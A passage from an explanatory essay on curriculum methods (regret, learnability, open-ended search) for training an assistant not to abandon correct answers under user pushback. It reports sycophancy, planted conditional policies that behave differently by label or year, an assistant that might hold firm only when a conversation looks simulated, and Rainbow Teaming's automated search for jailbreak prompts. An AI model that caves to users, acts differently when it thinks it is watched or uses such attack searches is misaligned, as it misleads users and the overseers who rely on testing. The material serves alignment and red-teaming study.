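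In Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, domain randomization failed when less than about 10% of training consisted of distinguishing scenarios. In Cheese on a Dish, the threshold was about 1%. The failing students kept their abilities and did well in ordinary scenarios, but in the distinguishing ones they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret methods worked when 1% of the scenarios were distinguishing, and some worked at lower shares. As the theory predicts, their generators usually picked distinguishing scenarios far more often than random sampling would. ACCEL with exact regret was robust at every share above zero in all three worlds, but each of the other methods failed below some share. Robust replay with sampled regret was generally the least robust.

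A regret run took about twice as long as a random one, so part of the advantage might come from the extra computation. The researchers checked this in Cheese on a Dish by training longer. When 0.1% of scenarios were distinguishing, random training gradually recovered after 200 million steps. At lower shares, random training still did worse after 1,500 million steps than most regret methods did after 200 million. This is fairly good evidence that the choice of scenarios matters, at least in this world.

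Generators that selected for low scores failed here much as they had in earlier maze experiments, and their students did badly even in ordinary mazes. In most runs of Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the mazes these generators kept had no path to the cheese, compared with about 18% of the ordinary mazes they could draw from.

The thresholds depend on details that have little to do with the task. In Cheese on a Dish, the student's input contained six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, which made the dish easier to learn. With one copy of each, random training worked fairly well even when distinguishing scenarios were rare. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved results, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough. A designer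 therefore couldn't assume that the 10% figure applies to conversations.

These results also suggest a simpler remedy. A developer who suspects that the assistant has learned to agree with users can add more conversations with mistaken users to the training set, without using regret. A regret curriculum is most useful against proxy goals that nobody has thought of, because the generator doesn't need a list of them. The curriculum would also respond to overcorrection. An assistant trained mostly on conversations with mistaken users might learn never to change its answer, and its regret would then rise in conversations where the user is right.

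### Why ACCEL did worse than random training in Keys and Chests

The clearest failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with sampled regret did worse than domain randomization. ACCEL worked well there with exact regret, so the failure came from the sampled estimate.

The mouse can open at most three chests in either kind of scenario, because each has only three keys or only three chests. When there are ten chests, a mouse wandering around with a key often bumps into one, so it eventually gets a high score by luck. When there are only three, lucky high scores are rare. The sampled estimate can therefore miss a large shortfall in the scenarios where collecting too many keys lowers the score. These invented scores illustrate the problem.

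| Scenario | Student's average | Best so far | True maximum | Sampled regret | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

A generator using the sampled figures would keep the first scenario and discard the second, although the second has more than twice the regret. ACCEL then makes edited copies of what it keeps, which compounds the error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that this is why ACCEL, the more flexible method, suffered more than robust replay did.

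The same thing would happen with the assistant that gives in to anyone who claims to be a physician, and the generator would favor conversations where the assistant's behavior is merely erratic. The experiments with exact regret show what the method could achieve if regret could be measured reliably, but no program can compute the best possible outcome of a conversation as it can for a maze.

### Can the generator reach the scenarios that matter?

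Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the student can train in distinguishing scenarios once the generator has identified them, but not that anyone knows the proxy goal. The regret methods failed when the training distribution contained no distinguishing scenarios and ACCEL's edits couldn't create any. When the researchers allowed ACCEL's edits to move the cheese, ACCEL filled its buffer with distinguishing scenarios even though the training distribution contained none.

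For the assistant under pushback, the generator must be able to vary whether the user is right. If every simulated user had a valid objection, varying their tone, stakes and claimed profession would never separate the two goals. This gap is easy to close. But the maze researchers knew to vary the position of the cheese, while a designer who doesn't know the proxy goal has to guess which features of a conversation the generator should be able to vary.

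Partial coverage also leaves gaps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested individual students from Cheese in the Corner on 122 versions of one maze, each with the cheese in a different place. Students trained with better methods succeeded in more positions, but some students still failed in some of them.

Some proxy goals may be impossible for any generator to expose. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built small language models to illustrate this. They first taught a model to imitate two characters. Alice answered multiple-choice questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, while Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions labeled A then raised accuracy on them from 0.40 to 0.63, but lowered it from 0.40 to 0 when the same questions were labeled B. Training had selected Alice, and no question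 labeled A could show that she would refuse those labeled B.

In another version, the labels were years. After training on tasks from 2025, the model improved on those tasks but still performed badly on tasks from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks did not help with 2027 tasks. The researchers planted these behaviors, so the experiments show that such failures are possible without showing that they are common. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes a general, formal argument that if a training environment is ambiguous between two goals, training may produce an agent that pursues either one elsewhere.

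For example, an assistant could learn to stand by correct answers when a conversation looks simulated and to give in otherwise. The distinguishing scenarios would be conversations that the assistant believes are real, and a generator could produce them only if its simulated users were convincing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues are optimistic about more capable models, because a more capable generator should be better at finding rare failures. Barzdukas and colleagues expect that more capable models will also notice more of the differences between training tasks and real use. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

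The student must also be able to tell scenarios apart. Suppose the assistant guesses the answer to an obscure question, and the user who disputes the guess may be right or wrong. The two conversations look identical, but the best reply differs. If the better reply scores 1 and the other scores 0, no policy can get its worst-case regret below 0.5. The assistant could then have a regret of 0.5 in easy conversations as well without raising its maximum. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) propose a refinement that keeps improving the student where its regret can still be reduced. For cases where the student can't tell scenarios apart, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker theorem, in which the guarantee loosens by the difference between the regret that is unavoidable in training and the regret that is unavoidable after deployment.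 This weaker theorem applies to conversations because there is much the assistant can't see, including whether a self-described physician is one.

### Is the reward right in rare cases?

The theory also assumes that the reward favors the true goal in distinguishing scenarios. In a maze it does, because the mouse either reaches the cheese or doesn't. For the assistant, the judge has to identify which side of the dispute is correct. It then has to score a polite refusal to concede above a pleasant concession when the assistant is right, and below it when the user is right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such corner cases.

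Suppose the judge overrates agreement, and in a conversation with a mistaken user it gives 0.9 to a reply that concedes and 0.6 to one that holds firm. If the assistant concedes, its measured regret is zero and the generator does not select the conversation. If it holds firm, its measured regret is 0.3, so the generator may select the conversation, and training would then push it to concede. Such conversations would make up 1% of training under random sampling, but a regret generator could make them a much larger share. The mechanism that corrects rare failures when the judge is right would then reinforce the judge's mistakes.

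A judge that is accurate on average may not be accurate enough. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) shows that a reward model can have a low error on its own data and still produce a policy with high regret, usually because training moves the policy into situations that the data did not cover. A regret generator moves the policy into such situations by design. Human judges make related errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, without becoming more accurate. A later section discusses measuring how often judges are right about rare conversations.

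Even a correct score may not separate bad outcomes from mediocre ones. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, 2026) point out that comparing results with the best possible performance can't distinguish beneficial outcomes from detrimental ones. They suggest comparing an agent's results with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. On a medical question, a regret of 0.3 could mean a vague reply or a harmful dose. A bound on regret therefore protects patients only if the judge scores harmful replies far below unhelpful ones.

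### Students that already have a goal

In the grid worlds, the regret curriculum supplied all of a student's training. A language model already has dispositions from pretraining and any earlier stages when value training begins, so a regret curriculum would often have to replace a wrong goal instead of preventing one.

Brown and Young's results suggest that this could be harder. They trained most of their agents to pursue one object and then a different one. After the second stage, the agents still valued features of the first object, even when the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, such as color, the agents valued the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

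But each training maze in those runs contained only the current goal object, so the agents lost no reward by continuing to value the old one. A regret generator could put both objects in the same maze, where pursuing the old one would reduce the agents' reward. The grid-world experiments did not test whether this would remove the old goal, which is closer to the problem in value training than anything they did test.

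## The case for training on what the model sometimes gets right

A regret curriculum needs an estimate of the best achievable score in every scenario. A simpler rule is to train the student on scenarios where it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, which requires only the student's own results. Even one success shows that a scenario is solvable, and the student hasn't mastered it if it still sometimes fails.

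### What regret estimates really select

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues arrived at this rule in *No Regrets* (2024) after checking which levels regret methods choose. They built JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot steers around obstacles using laser range readings. When four robots shared the space, the leading regret methods did no better than choosing levels at random.

To find out why, Rutherford and colleagues took the best student trained by prioritized level replay and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. Among solvable levels, true regret falls as the success rate rises, but the two standard estimates of regret, MaxMC and positive value loss, rose with the success rate (correlations of 0.61 and 0.51). As a result, the students spent most of their training on levels they had already mastered. The average success rate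 on levels in the replay buffers was about 85% for prioritized level replay and at least 94% for ACCEL. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is the cause, because both estimates rely on its predictions of reward, and a robot that sees little of its surroundings can't predict its reward well.

The finding counts against the estimates of regret, not the goal of reducing it. Scoring levels by the student's failure rate and allowing only solvable ones comes close to measuring true regret, and students trained this way did about as well as with the new method. Without the solvability check, students did badly because impossible levels ranked highest.

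### Learnability

The replacement score is learnability, p(1−p), where p is the student's success rate in a scenario. It equals the variance of a success-or-failure outcome. Let X be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average of X is p. Since X² = X, the average of X² is also p, and so

Var(X) = p − p² = p(1−p).

Learnability is p(1−p), where p is the student's success rate. It is 0.25 when the student succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Twice the learnability is the chance that two independent attempts turn out differently. Rutherford and colleagues also interpret learnability as expected improvement, where p is how often the student has a success to learn from and 1−p is how much it could still gain. They cite a proof that, in two simple learning settings, picking the scenario with the highest learnability maximizes expected improvement at each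 step.

Their method, Sampling for Learnability, repeats three steps. These are the default settings:

1. Generate 5,000 random levels and have the student attempt them with learning switched off.
2. Calculate p(1−p) for each level and keep the top 1,000.
3. Train for 50 updates, with half of each batch from the levels kept and half from new random ones. Then start again with a new set.

In JaxNav, the levels that the method selected had an average success rate of 59%. Their learnability was 0.22, compared with 0.01 for random levels.

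### Results in the worst cases

Most random levels are easy, so an average over them hides rare failures. Rutherford and colleagues therefore designed a test of the worst cases. They drew 10,000 solvable levels, ran each student ten times on each, and selected the 1% (or another small share) where that student did worst. They then ran the student again on those levels and reported the new success rate, so that bad luck in the first round wouldn't count as a weakness. The same procedure would suit an assistant if someone could screen out conversations in which no response could succeed.

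With one robot, all the methods had similar averages, but the learnability students did better on their worst levels. Out of 10,000 levels, there were 70 that they nearly always solved and that students trained on random levels almost never solved. There were no levels where the reverse was true. Learnability also beat the regret methods with four robots. In ordinary mazes, most methods did about equally well on hand-designed tests, and learnability led only on the worst levels. It did best again in XLand-Minigrid, where the rules and goals vary as well as the layout.

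The precise formula matters somewhat. A version that gave equal weight to every level with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 still beat the regret methods in the two environments where the researchers tried it, though by a smaller margin. Moving the formula's peak from a success rate of 0.5 to 0.6 improved results slightly in JaxNav, and moving it to 0.99 made them much worse.

TRACED, a later method from Cho and colleagues, keeps regret but adds a prediction-error term to the estimate. In JaxNav with four robots, it performed about as well as Sampling for Learnability, although this comparison covered three runs and about a fifth of the original training length. In mazes, the prediction-error term raised the average success rate from 49% to 65%, and a second addition, co-learnability, raised it to 70%. Co-learnability measures how far the estimated regret of replayed scenarios falls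 after the student trains on a given scenario. A developer would like to know this about conversations, since practice with users who say they are physicians ought to help with users who say they are lawyers. But the formula gives the same credit to every scenario trained in the same step, so it is a crude measure of transfer.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* combines learnability with a language model that writes new levels as programs for Craftax, a survival game. The method picks a level that the student solves at least half the time, favoring high learnability, and prompts the language model to write a variation. Students finished with an average score of 48.6, compared with 41.6 for the best alternative. Picking the levels to vary at random lowered the score only to 46.4, but success against two late-game enemies fell from 15% and 11% to under 1%.

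The paper also acknowledges a weakness in the score. If chance decides the outcome of a level, the success rate stays near 0.5 however long the model trains, and the method keeps selecting that level. The same would happen with a conversation if the judge's verdict were close to a coin flip, as it might be when careful readers disagree about the right reply. The paper suggests also measuring whether the success rate is changing, since practice won't change it when the outcome is random.

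### Why the rule suits language-model training

GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if every reply in the group gets the same reward, which is always the case when learnability is zero. Otherwise, it gives reply i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/s,

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the group's average and s is the standard deviation. Training makes replies with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

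Koyluoglu shows that if k of G replies succeed, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 2√(G(G−1)) · √(k(G−k))/G. With eight replies, this is about 7.5 for an even split and 4.9 for a single success or failure. A lone success therefore has about two thirds of the effect of an even split. Prompts on which the model usually succeeds or usually fails are a problem mainly because they seldom produce a group with both successes and failures.

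Training can still have a small effect when no group of sampled answers contains both right and wrong ones. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 math problems, each of which a small model had got either right every time or wrong every time in 512 attempts. The reward had no influence, leaving only a penalty that kept the model close to its starting point.

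*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to other algorithms. It shows that, under some assumptions, the improvement from one small update is at most p(1−p) times a factor that depends on the model. High learnability therefore allows a large improvement but doesn't guarantee one. In GRPO, this limit doesn't depend on p(1−p), because dividing by s cancels it.

Their method draws four times as many questions as it needs, has the model try each one eight times, and trains on the quarter with the highest learnability. With PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the model matched the best accuracy of ordinary training on competition math in 2.5 times fewer steps. Each step took 280 seconds instead of 220, so the model reached that accuracy about twice as fast. Its final accuracy was 21.8%, compared with 19.1% for ordinary training. With GRPO, another reinforcement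 learning algorithm, the method needed 1.5 times fewer steps.

Other methods avoid the extra attempts. *Prompt replay* (2026) stores prompts with success rates near 0.5 and reuses them. Koyluoglu sorts prompts into nine bins by how many of eight answers the untrained model gets right, then tracks how much the rewards in each bin currently vary. The method usually picks the bin with the most variation but occasionally retries the others. It raised the best accuracy on held-out math problems from 41.6% to 42.9%, compared with 37.5% for the untrained model. Selecting prompts once, before training, achieved half to two thirds of that gain, so much of the gain doesn't require an adaptive curriculum.

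These gains are modest, and they come from math, where a program can check the answer. The most relevant result for value training is Koyluoglu's test on a research task with graded scores, where the method needed 45% as many replies as uniform sampling to reach the same final score. Rutherford and colleagues had suggested using the variance of the rewards when scores are graded, but they tested only tasks that end in success or failure.

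### Should training skip easy cases?

Training only on scenarios with nonzero learnability would exclude conversations the assistant already handles, and it may then forget how to handle them. In mazes, Rutherford and colleagues got slightly better results when half of the levels were random than when all were selected, but in JaxNav they found the opposite. In *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Chen (2026) take students along paths from easy levels to hard ones, moving on when the student's reward passes a threshold. Their method keeps adding easy starting levels, and the student practices these again only if it no longer passes them. A developer could likewise keep testing the assistant on easy conversations and train only on those it now handles worse.

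The other objection is that easy cases may prepare a model for hard ones. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tested this on refusals of harmful requests, which makes it one of the few direct tests of a curriculum on values. They used three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with their built-in safety training removed. The training method was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of a safe and an unsafe reply to the same prompt. Their procedure works like this:

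1. The untrained model replies to each prompt. A sentence encoder turns its reply and the two supplied replies into vectors.
2. The difficulty score is m = cos(model's reply, safe reply) − cos(model's reply, unsafe reply). A high m means that the model's reply already resembles the safe one, so the pair is easy.
3. The researchers sort the pairs from easy to hard and divide them into three stages.
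4. Each stage starts with its easiest pairs and gradually admits harder ones. A fraction t/T of the way through, about √(t/T) of the pairs are available.
5. After each stage, the current model becomes the reference against which DPO measures further change.

On three sets of prompts unlike the training data, the share of harmful replies averaged 9.9%, compared with 23.5% for ordinary DPO. Across five kinds of jailbreak (attempts to trick a model into a harmful reply), the success rate fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. Over-refusal stayed close to zero, but scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points. The improvement was largest for types of harm that were rare in the training data, where harmful replies fell from 29.7% to 7.5%.

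Partial versions of the procedure also helped. The averages below are calculated from the results Kumar and colleagues report for each model and prompt set.

| Training | Harmful replies on unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|
| Random order | 23.5% |
| Fixed order, easy to hard | 19.3% |
| Three stages, random order within each | 19.1% |
| One stage, gradually admitting harder pairs | 13.9% |
| Full procedure | 9.9% |

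Gradual admission changes how much the model trains on each pair, as well as the order. If each batch samples evenly from the pairs admitted so far, about 75% of a stage's training is on its easier half. The improvement might therefore come partly from training less on the hardest pairs, some of which could be mislabeled. Kumar and colleagues did not test a hard-to-easy order, which would have helped separate this effect from the effect of order.

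The experiment also doesn't show that training on mastered cases helps. Before training, the models gave harmful replies to 73% to 94% of the test prompts, so many of the "easy" pairs were probably cases the models still got wrong. When the researchers started from the ordinary releases of the same models, which already refused nearly everything harmful, little was left to improve. The results support starting with the easier failures, which is compatible with selecting by learnability.

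### Constant failures and rare failures

Learnability has a more serious problem in value training, because the worst failures may be those that happen always or almost never. In the table, holding firm scores 1, giving in scores 0, and the best achievable score is 1.

| The assistant's behavior in a scenario | p | Learnability | Chance that eight replies are mixed | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
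| Gives in half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 99% | 0.5 |
| Gives in one time in twenty | 0.95 | 0.048 | 34% | 0.05 |
| Gives in once in a thousand times | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.001 |
| Always gives in | 0 | 0 | 0% | 1 |

A scenario in which the assistant always gives in has the highest possible regret but zero learnability, so the generator won't choose it, and it would give GRPO no learning signal anyway. If an assistant always fails in one kind of conversation and always succeeds in every other, learnability is zero everywhere and the curriculum has nothing to select. Learnability therefore can't provide the worst-case guarantee that minimax regret offers in theory, although the standard regret estimates would miss this failure too.

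The rare failure's learnability is 250 times lower than the even split's. In ten attempts, the assistant would show no failure about 99% of the time, and it would take nearly 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Errors by the judge would also hide the rare failure. If the judge wrongly fails one good reply in ten, a conversation that the assistant handles perfectly appears to have a success rate of 0.9 and a learnability of 0.09, about 90 times the true figure for the rare failure.

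True regret also ranks the rare failure low, because both measures give a grave mistake the same weight as a trivial one. A developer could penalize grave failures more. If the penalty is L points instead of 1, regret becomes 0.001·L and the variance of the score becomes roughly 0.001·L². With L = 100, regret is 0.1 and the variance is about 10, which is 40 times that of the even split. The scenario would then rank first, but only after the failure had appeared in a sample. GRPO would cancel the larger penalty, because dividing by the standard deviation s gives seven good replies and one bad one the same advantages whether L is 1 or 100. Leaving out the division would preserve the penalty, and Foster and colleagues report that several attempts to replicate a well-known reasoning model worked much better without it.

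When a model always fails, the obvious remedy is to start with demonstrations. If imitating good replies raised the success rate from 0 to 5%, a third of the groups would be mixed and reinforcement learning could take over. The DPO experiment worked on models that failed most of the time partly because each pair supplied a safe reply, so the model didn't have to find one. But developers must first identify which scenarios need demonstrations, and a success rate of zero doesn't distinguish a bad habit from a scenario where no reply would score well. If the judge scores a demonstration highly, a good reply is possible, and the gap between that score and the model's estimates regret. Developers could therefore use regret to find where the model needs demonstrations, and learnability to choose what it practices afterward.

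Another remedy is to find an easier version of the same scenario. The models in the SPINE study failed in roughly a quarter to a half of cases within five turns, and far more often within 25. A developer could start with the shorter arguments, which are close to the most learnable range, and lengthen them as the assistant improved. *Dreaming in Code* similarly gives the student extra equipment and later takes it away. Some failures may also become learnable without special treatment. Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of queries went from uniform to mixed results during training, which is a reason to retest failed scenarios instead of discarding them.

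When a model rarely fails in a scenario, training needs harder versions of that scenario. An assistant that gives in once in a thousand ordinary disputes might give in half the time under some combination of claimed expertise, tone and persistence. Disputes with that combination would have the highest possible learnability, but the success rate in ordinary disputes doesn't indicate which combination it is.

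## The case for searching widely for new situations

Regret and learnability rank the scenarios a generator already has, but they don't help it find the rare combination of claimed expertise, tone and persistence that makes a usually firm assistant give in. Researchers who favor open-ended search, which keeps producing new kinds of problems, think a generator should be rewarded for variety as well as for exposing failures.

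A generator rewarded only for finding failures has little incentive to look for a second weakness once it has found one. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, list this among the known limits of regret-based methods, because high-regret scenarios may all be alike. Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, trained an attacker in a simple game to create enemies that defeat a team of four defenders. The trained attacker put a sturdy enemy in front of a damaging one in 98% of games and attacked from both sides at once in 94%. Hill presents these figures as evidence that the attacker had learned real tactics, but they also suggest that it had settled on only a few.

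Work on language models gives clearer evidence. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for prompts that draw unsafe replies from a model. The search normally discards a new prompt if its wording is too close to that of the prompt it came from. When the researchers removed this filter, the share of successful prompts in the final collection rose from 92% to 99%, but a measure of how much the prompts overlapped in wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had reused its most effective prompts with small changes, so a developer would learn less from the unfiltered collection about where the model fails.

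### POET: many problems at once

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, developed an influential method of open-ended search on the two-legged walking task that ACCEL's developers later used. POET keeps up to 20 terrains at a time, each with its own agent. It starts with flat ground and one untrained agent, then repeats these steps, some of them only at intervals:

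1. Find the terrains whose agents score at least 200. Only these can have offspring. (To solve a terrain, an agent must reach the end with a score of at least 230.)
2. Make up to 512 copies of these terrains, with random changes to features such as the height of the stumps and the width of the gaps.
3. Have the parent terrain's agent try each copy. Discard the copy if the score is below 50, which means it is too hard, or above 300, which means it is too easy.
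4. Rank the remaining copies by novelty, which is the average distance between a terrain's settings and those of the five most similar terrains so far. Admit the most novel ones and retire the oldest terrains to make room.
5. Train each agent on its own terrain.
6. Try each agent on the other terrains, both as it is and after one step of training there. If a visiting agent outscores the resident, a copy of it takes over.

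The limits in step 3 serve roughly the same purpose as regret or learnability in other methods, and step 4 adds the pressure for variety.

POET produced terrains that its own agents could cross but agents trained in other ways could not. Wang and colleagues trained new agents directly on three of these terrains, five times each, and the best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These agents had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling. The researchers also tried a conventional curriculum that started with flat ground and moved toward one of POET's terrains in small steps, using as much computation as POET had used to get there. Agents trained this way often crossed the easiest of three grades of terrain but fell well short on the other two.

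Transfer between terrains explains much of the difference. Without it, POET solved no terrains of the hardest grade. In one run, the agent on flat ground learned to shuffle along on its knees. A copy moved to a terrain with small stumps, where it eventually had to stand up to get over them. Back on flat ground, this copy replaced the kneeling agent and reached a score of 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling agent after the same amount of training. About half of the roughly 19,000 transfer attempts in each run succeeded.

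This result supports variety because nobody would have chosen stumps to improve walking on flat ground. An assistant might similarly learn to handle self-described physicians by practicing with upset customers. But POET trains many specialists, and a developer usually wants one assistant. In a single model, practice in one kind of conversation affects all the others without a separate transfer step, and it can make the model worse at them. POET accepts a transfer only if it improves the score, but a developer would have to test for harmful transfer after each round of training.

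### A grid with one winner per cell

Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of items that are each good and differ from one another. In a widely used version, MAP-Elites, the designer chooses a few features and divides each into categories to form a grid. The search picks an item from the grid, changes it, scores the result and finds its cell. If that cell is empty or holds an item with a lower score, the search puts the new item there. Items compete only with others in their own cell, so a high-scoring item can't displace items in other cells.

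In a test of how the assistant handles pushback, the features could be the kind of pressure and the topic. Each number in this invented example is the share of trials in which the assistant abandons a correct answer, measured at the start and after a few hundred rounds.

| Kind of pressure | Medicine | History | Car repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims expertise | 0.60 → 0.60 | empty → 0.30 | empty → 0.35 |
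| Appeals to emotion | empty → 0.55 | 0.10 → 0.45 | empty → 0.50 |
| Repeats the claim | empty → 0.05 | empty → 0.05 | 0.05 → 0.10 |

The search starts with three conversations. It picks the one with the self-described physician and rewrites it for the empty cell that combines claimed expertise with car repair. The user is now a mechanic who disputes what the assistant said about brake fluid. The assistant gives in 35% of the time, so the conversation fills the cell. The next rewrite turns the mechanic into a driver who is distraught about an expensive repair, and the assistant gives in 50% of the time. A third rewrite turns the driver into a student who has just failed a history exam. The assistant gives in to the student 45% of the time, so this conversation replaces the one already in its cell, which had a rate of 10%.

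*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) evaluates such grids by coverage, which is the share of cells that contain anything, and by the quality-diversity score, which is the sum of the scores in all the cells. Here coverage rises from 33% to 100% and the quality-diversity score from 0.75 to 2.95. A generator that only refined the physician conversation, raising its rate to 0.80, would finish with 11% coverage and a quality-diversity score of 0.80. It would also not reveal the most useful finding, that emotional appeals work on every topic while plain repetition hardly works at all.

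The three conversations in the bottom row count toward coverage, but the assistant already handles them well, so their place in the grid isn't reason enough to train on them. A developer could use the grid to find candidates and then train only on the cells with high regret.

### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan and colleagues applied MAP-Elites to prompts. Their grid had ten categories of risk, such as fraud or self-harm, and ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspellings. One round works like this:

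1. Pick a prompt at random from the grid, and pick a different cell as the target, favoring cells where the current prompt is weak.
2. Have a language model, the mutator, rewrite the prompt once for the new risk category and once for the new style.
3. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the original's. This removed about 24% of the rewrites.
4. Send the prompt to the model under test.
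5. Show a judge this reply and the reply to the prompt that now holds the target cell. The judge decides which is more unsafe, by majority vote over several comparisons in both orders, and the winner keeps the cell.

The researchers had the judge compare replies instead of scoring them because language models agree with people more often on comparisons than on scores. A search can also reach the top of a fixed scale, and then the scores no longer show which prompts are better.

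After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the grid drew unsafe replies from the small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and 98% did so from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates don't describe current systems. The comparisons between methods are more likely to hold for newer models. The search found fewer successful attacks when it wrote each prompt from scratch or could only rewrite prompts within their own cells. As in POET, a result of one kind was often a good starting point for finding another.

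Rainbow Teaming also compares its search with PAIR, an earlier method that attacks one harmful behavior at a time. According to one automatic classifier, PAIR with the same mutator got the model to produce 11 of 100 behaviors, and Rainbow Teaming got it to produce 41. A different classifier put the totals at 1 and 7, so the ranking held but the size of the problem depended heavily on the classifier. In a version for cybersecurity, the automatic judge marked every prompt in the grid as a success, while human experts agreed on 80% to 94% of them. The grid keeps whichever prompt the judge picks for each cell, so it accumulates the judge's mistakes, much as a regret generator does.

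### What training on the finds did

Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, which produced 1,500 prompts. They had a larger model write safe refusals for 1,200 of them, fine-tuned the small model on those prompts and refusals, and tested it on the other 300 prompts. The share of successful attacks fell from 92% to 0.3%. The success rate of PAIR, another attack method, fell from 14% to zero, although the model had not trained on PAIR's prompts. Scores on tests of math and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point.

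The researchers then ran the whole search again on the fine-tuned model, and 39% of the prompts in the new grid succeeded. The 300 test prompts had come from the same search of the original model as the training prompts, so the 0.3% shows that the model had learned to refuse attacks like those it trained on. The new search could adapt to the fine-tuned model, which makes 39% the more informative figure for a developer who expects users to keep trying. It is still less than half of the original rate, and the researchers expect further rounds of search and training to lower it.

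This is good evidence that a varied set of failures can serve as training data, but weaker evidence that the variety itself helped, because the experiment did not include a model fine-tuned on an equally large but repetitive set. Every training example was also a refusal. A grid for pushback would need a third feature, whether the user is right, to avoid teaching an assistant to reject valid corrections.

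*RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps every prompt that passes a quality threshold in each cell of the grid, where earlier methods kept only one. This gives the search more prompts to rewrite and provides several examples of each weakness for training.

### Who chooses the features?

The main objection to this approach is that someone has to choose what counts as different. Samvelyan and colleagues note that the chosen features determine which kinds of variety their search favors. A grid can look full while missing the feature that matters most. For example, a grid of pressure by topic would not include the placement of an answer-format instruction, which made a large difference in the study by Gupta and colleagues. More seriously, a grid of risk categories and attack styles could be filled with only chats without tools, and so miss the gap that Kutasov and colleagues found in the safety training of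 Claude 4 models.

Adding more features soon becomes impractical. A grid with four categories for each of the eight dimensions in the study by Seo and colleagues would have 65,536 cells, and a search of 2,000 rounds would leave at least 97% of them empty.

One reply is to drop the grid and group prompts by similarity. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, tested this with two measures of similarity. The first compares numerical summaries of the prompts' meaning, and the second uses a model that predicts whether each prompt implies the other. On 3,139 prompts, the first measure produced groups that mostly kept to one topic, while the second, combined with a method that links prompts in chains, produced a few large groups of mixed topics. So the designer still chooses what counts as different, though less visibly. The researchers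 then ran ten searches with each set-up. In all of them, the most successful prompts became less varied in meaning as the search continued, and set-ups that kept more groups did not reliably end with more varied prompts.

A better defense of the grid is that every method of collecting scenarios favors some features over others, and a grid at least makes the choice explicit. Anyone can read the list of features and notice that tools are missing. A grid also ensures that the search covers both possibilities for a feature known to matter, such as whether the user is right. It is much less useful for finding weaknesses nobody has thought of, which open-ended search is supposed to find.

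### Asking a language model what is interesting

A situation can also be new without being important. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) points out that an agent rewarded for new tasks could spend forever arranging silverware in slightly different ways. The paper argues that formulas for novelty invite this kind of gaming, because a search that targets a measure finds items that score well without being interesting. A conversational generator could similarly produce a thousand users with different hobbies who all dispute the answer in the same way.

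Their alternative is to use a language model, which has been trained on a great deal of text about what people find interesting or dull. The method first measures learning progress, which is how much the agent's success rate on a task has changed recently. A fall counts as well as a rise, so the method also returns to tasks that the agent is forgetting. The language model is told which tasks the agent already does well and predicts which others a person would find worth learning. The method then multiplies the chance of picking a task by 0.001 if the model predicts that it is dull.

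Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of Minecraft, where they mixed 15 useful tasks with 90 dull ones and 1,023 that were extremely hard. Agents learned more than they did when tasks were chosen at random or by learning progress alone. But the dull tasks were repetitions with different numbers, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one. Recognizing these is much easier than judging whether a new kind of conversation matters. A language model may also share the blind spots of the people whose writing it learned from, or of the assistant it is supposed to test.

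In value training, a situation's importance depends partly on how often it comes up and how much harm a bad reply would do. A developer can estimate frequency from usage records and harm from expert advice, without asking a model which situations are interesting. Neither source covers situations that have not happened yet, and for those a model's opinion may be the best available guide.

### Environments written by language models

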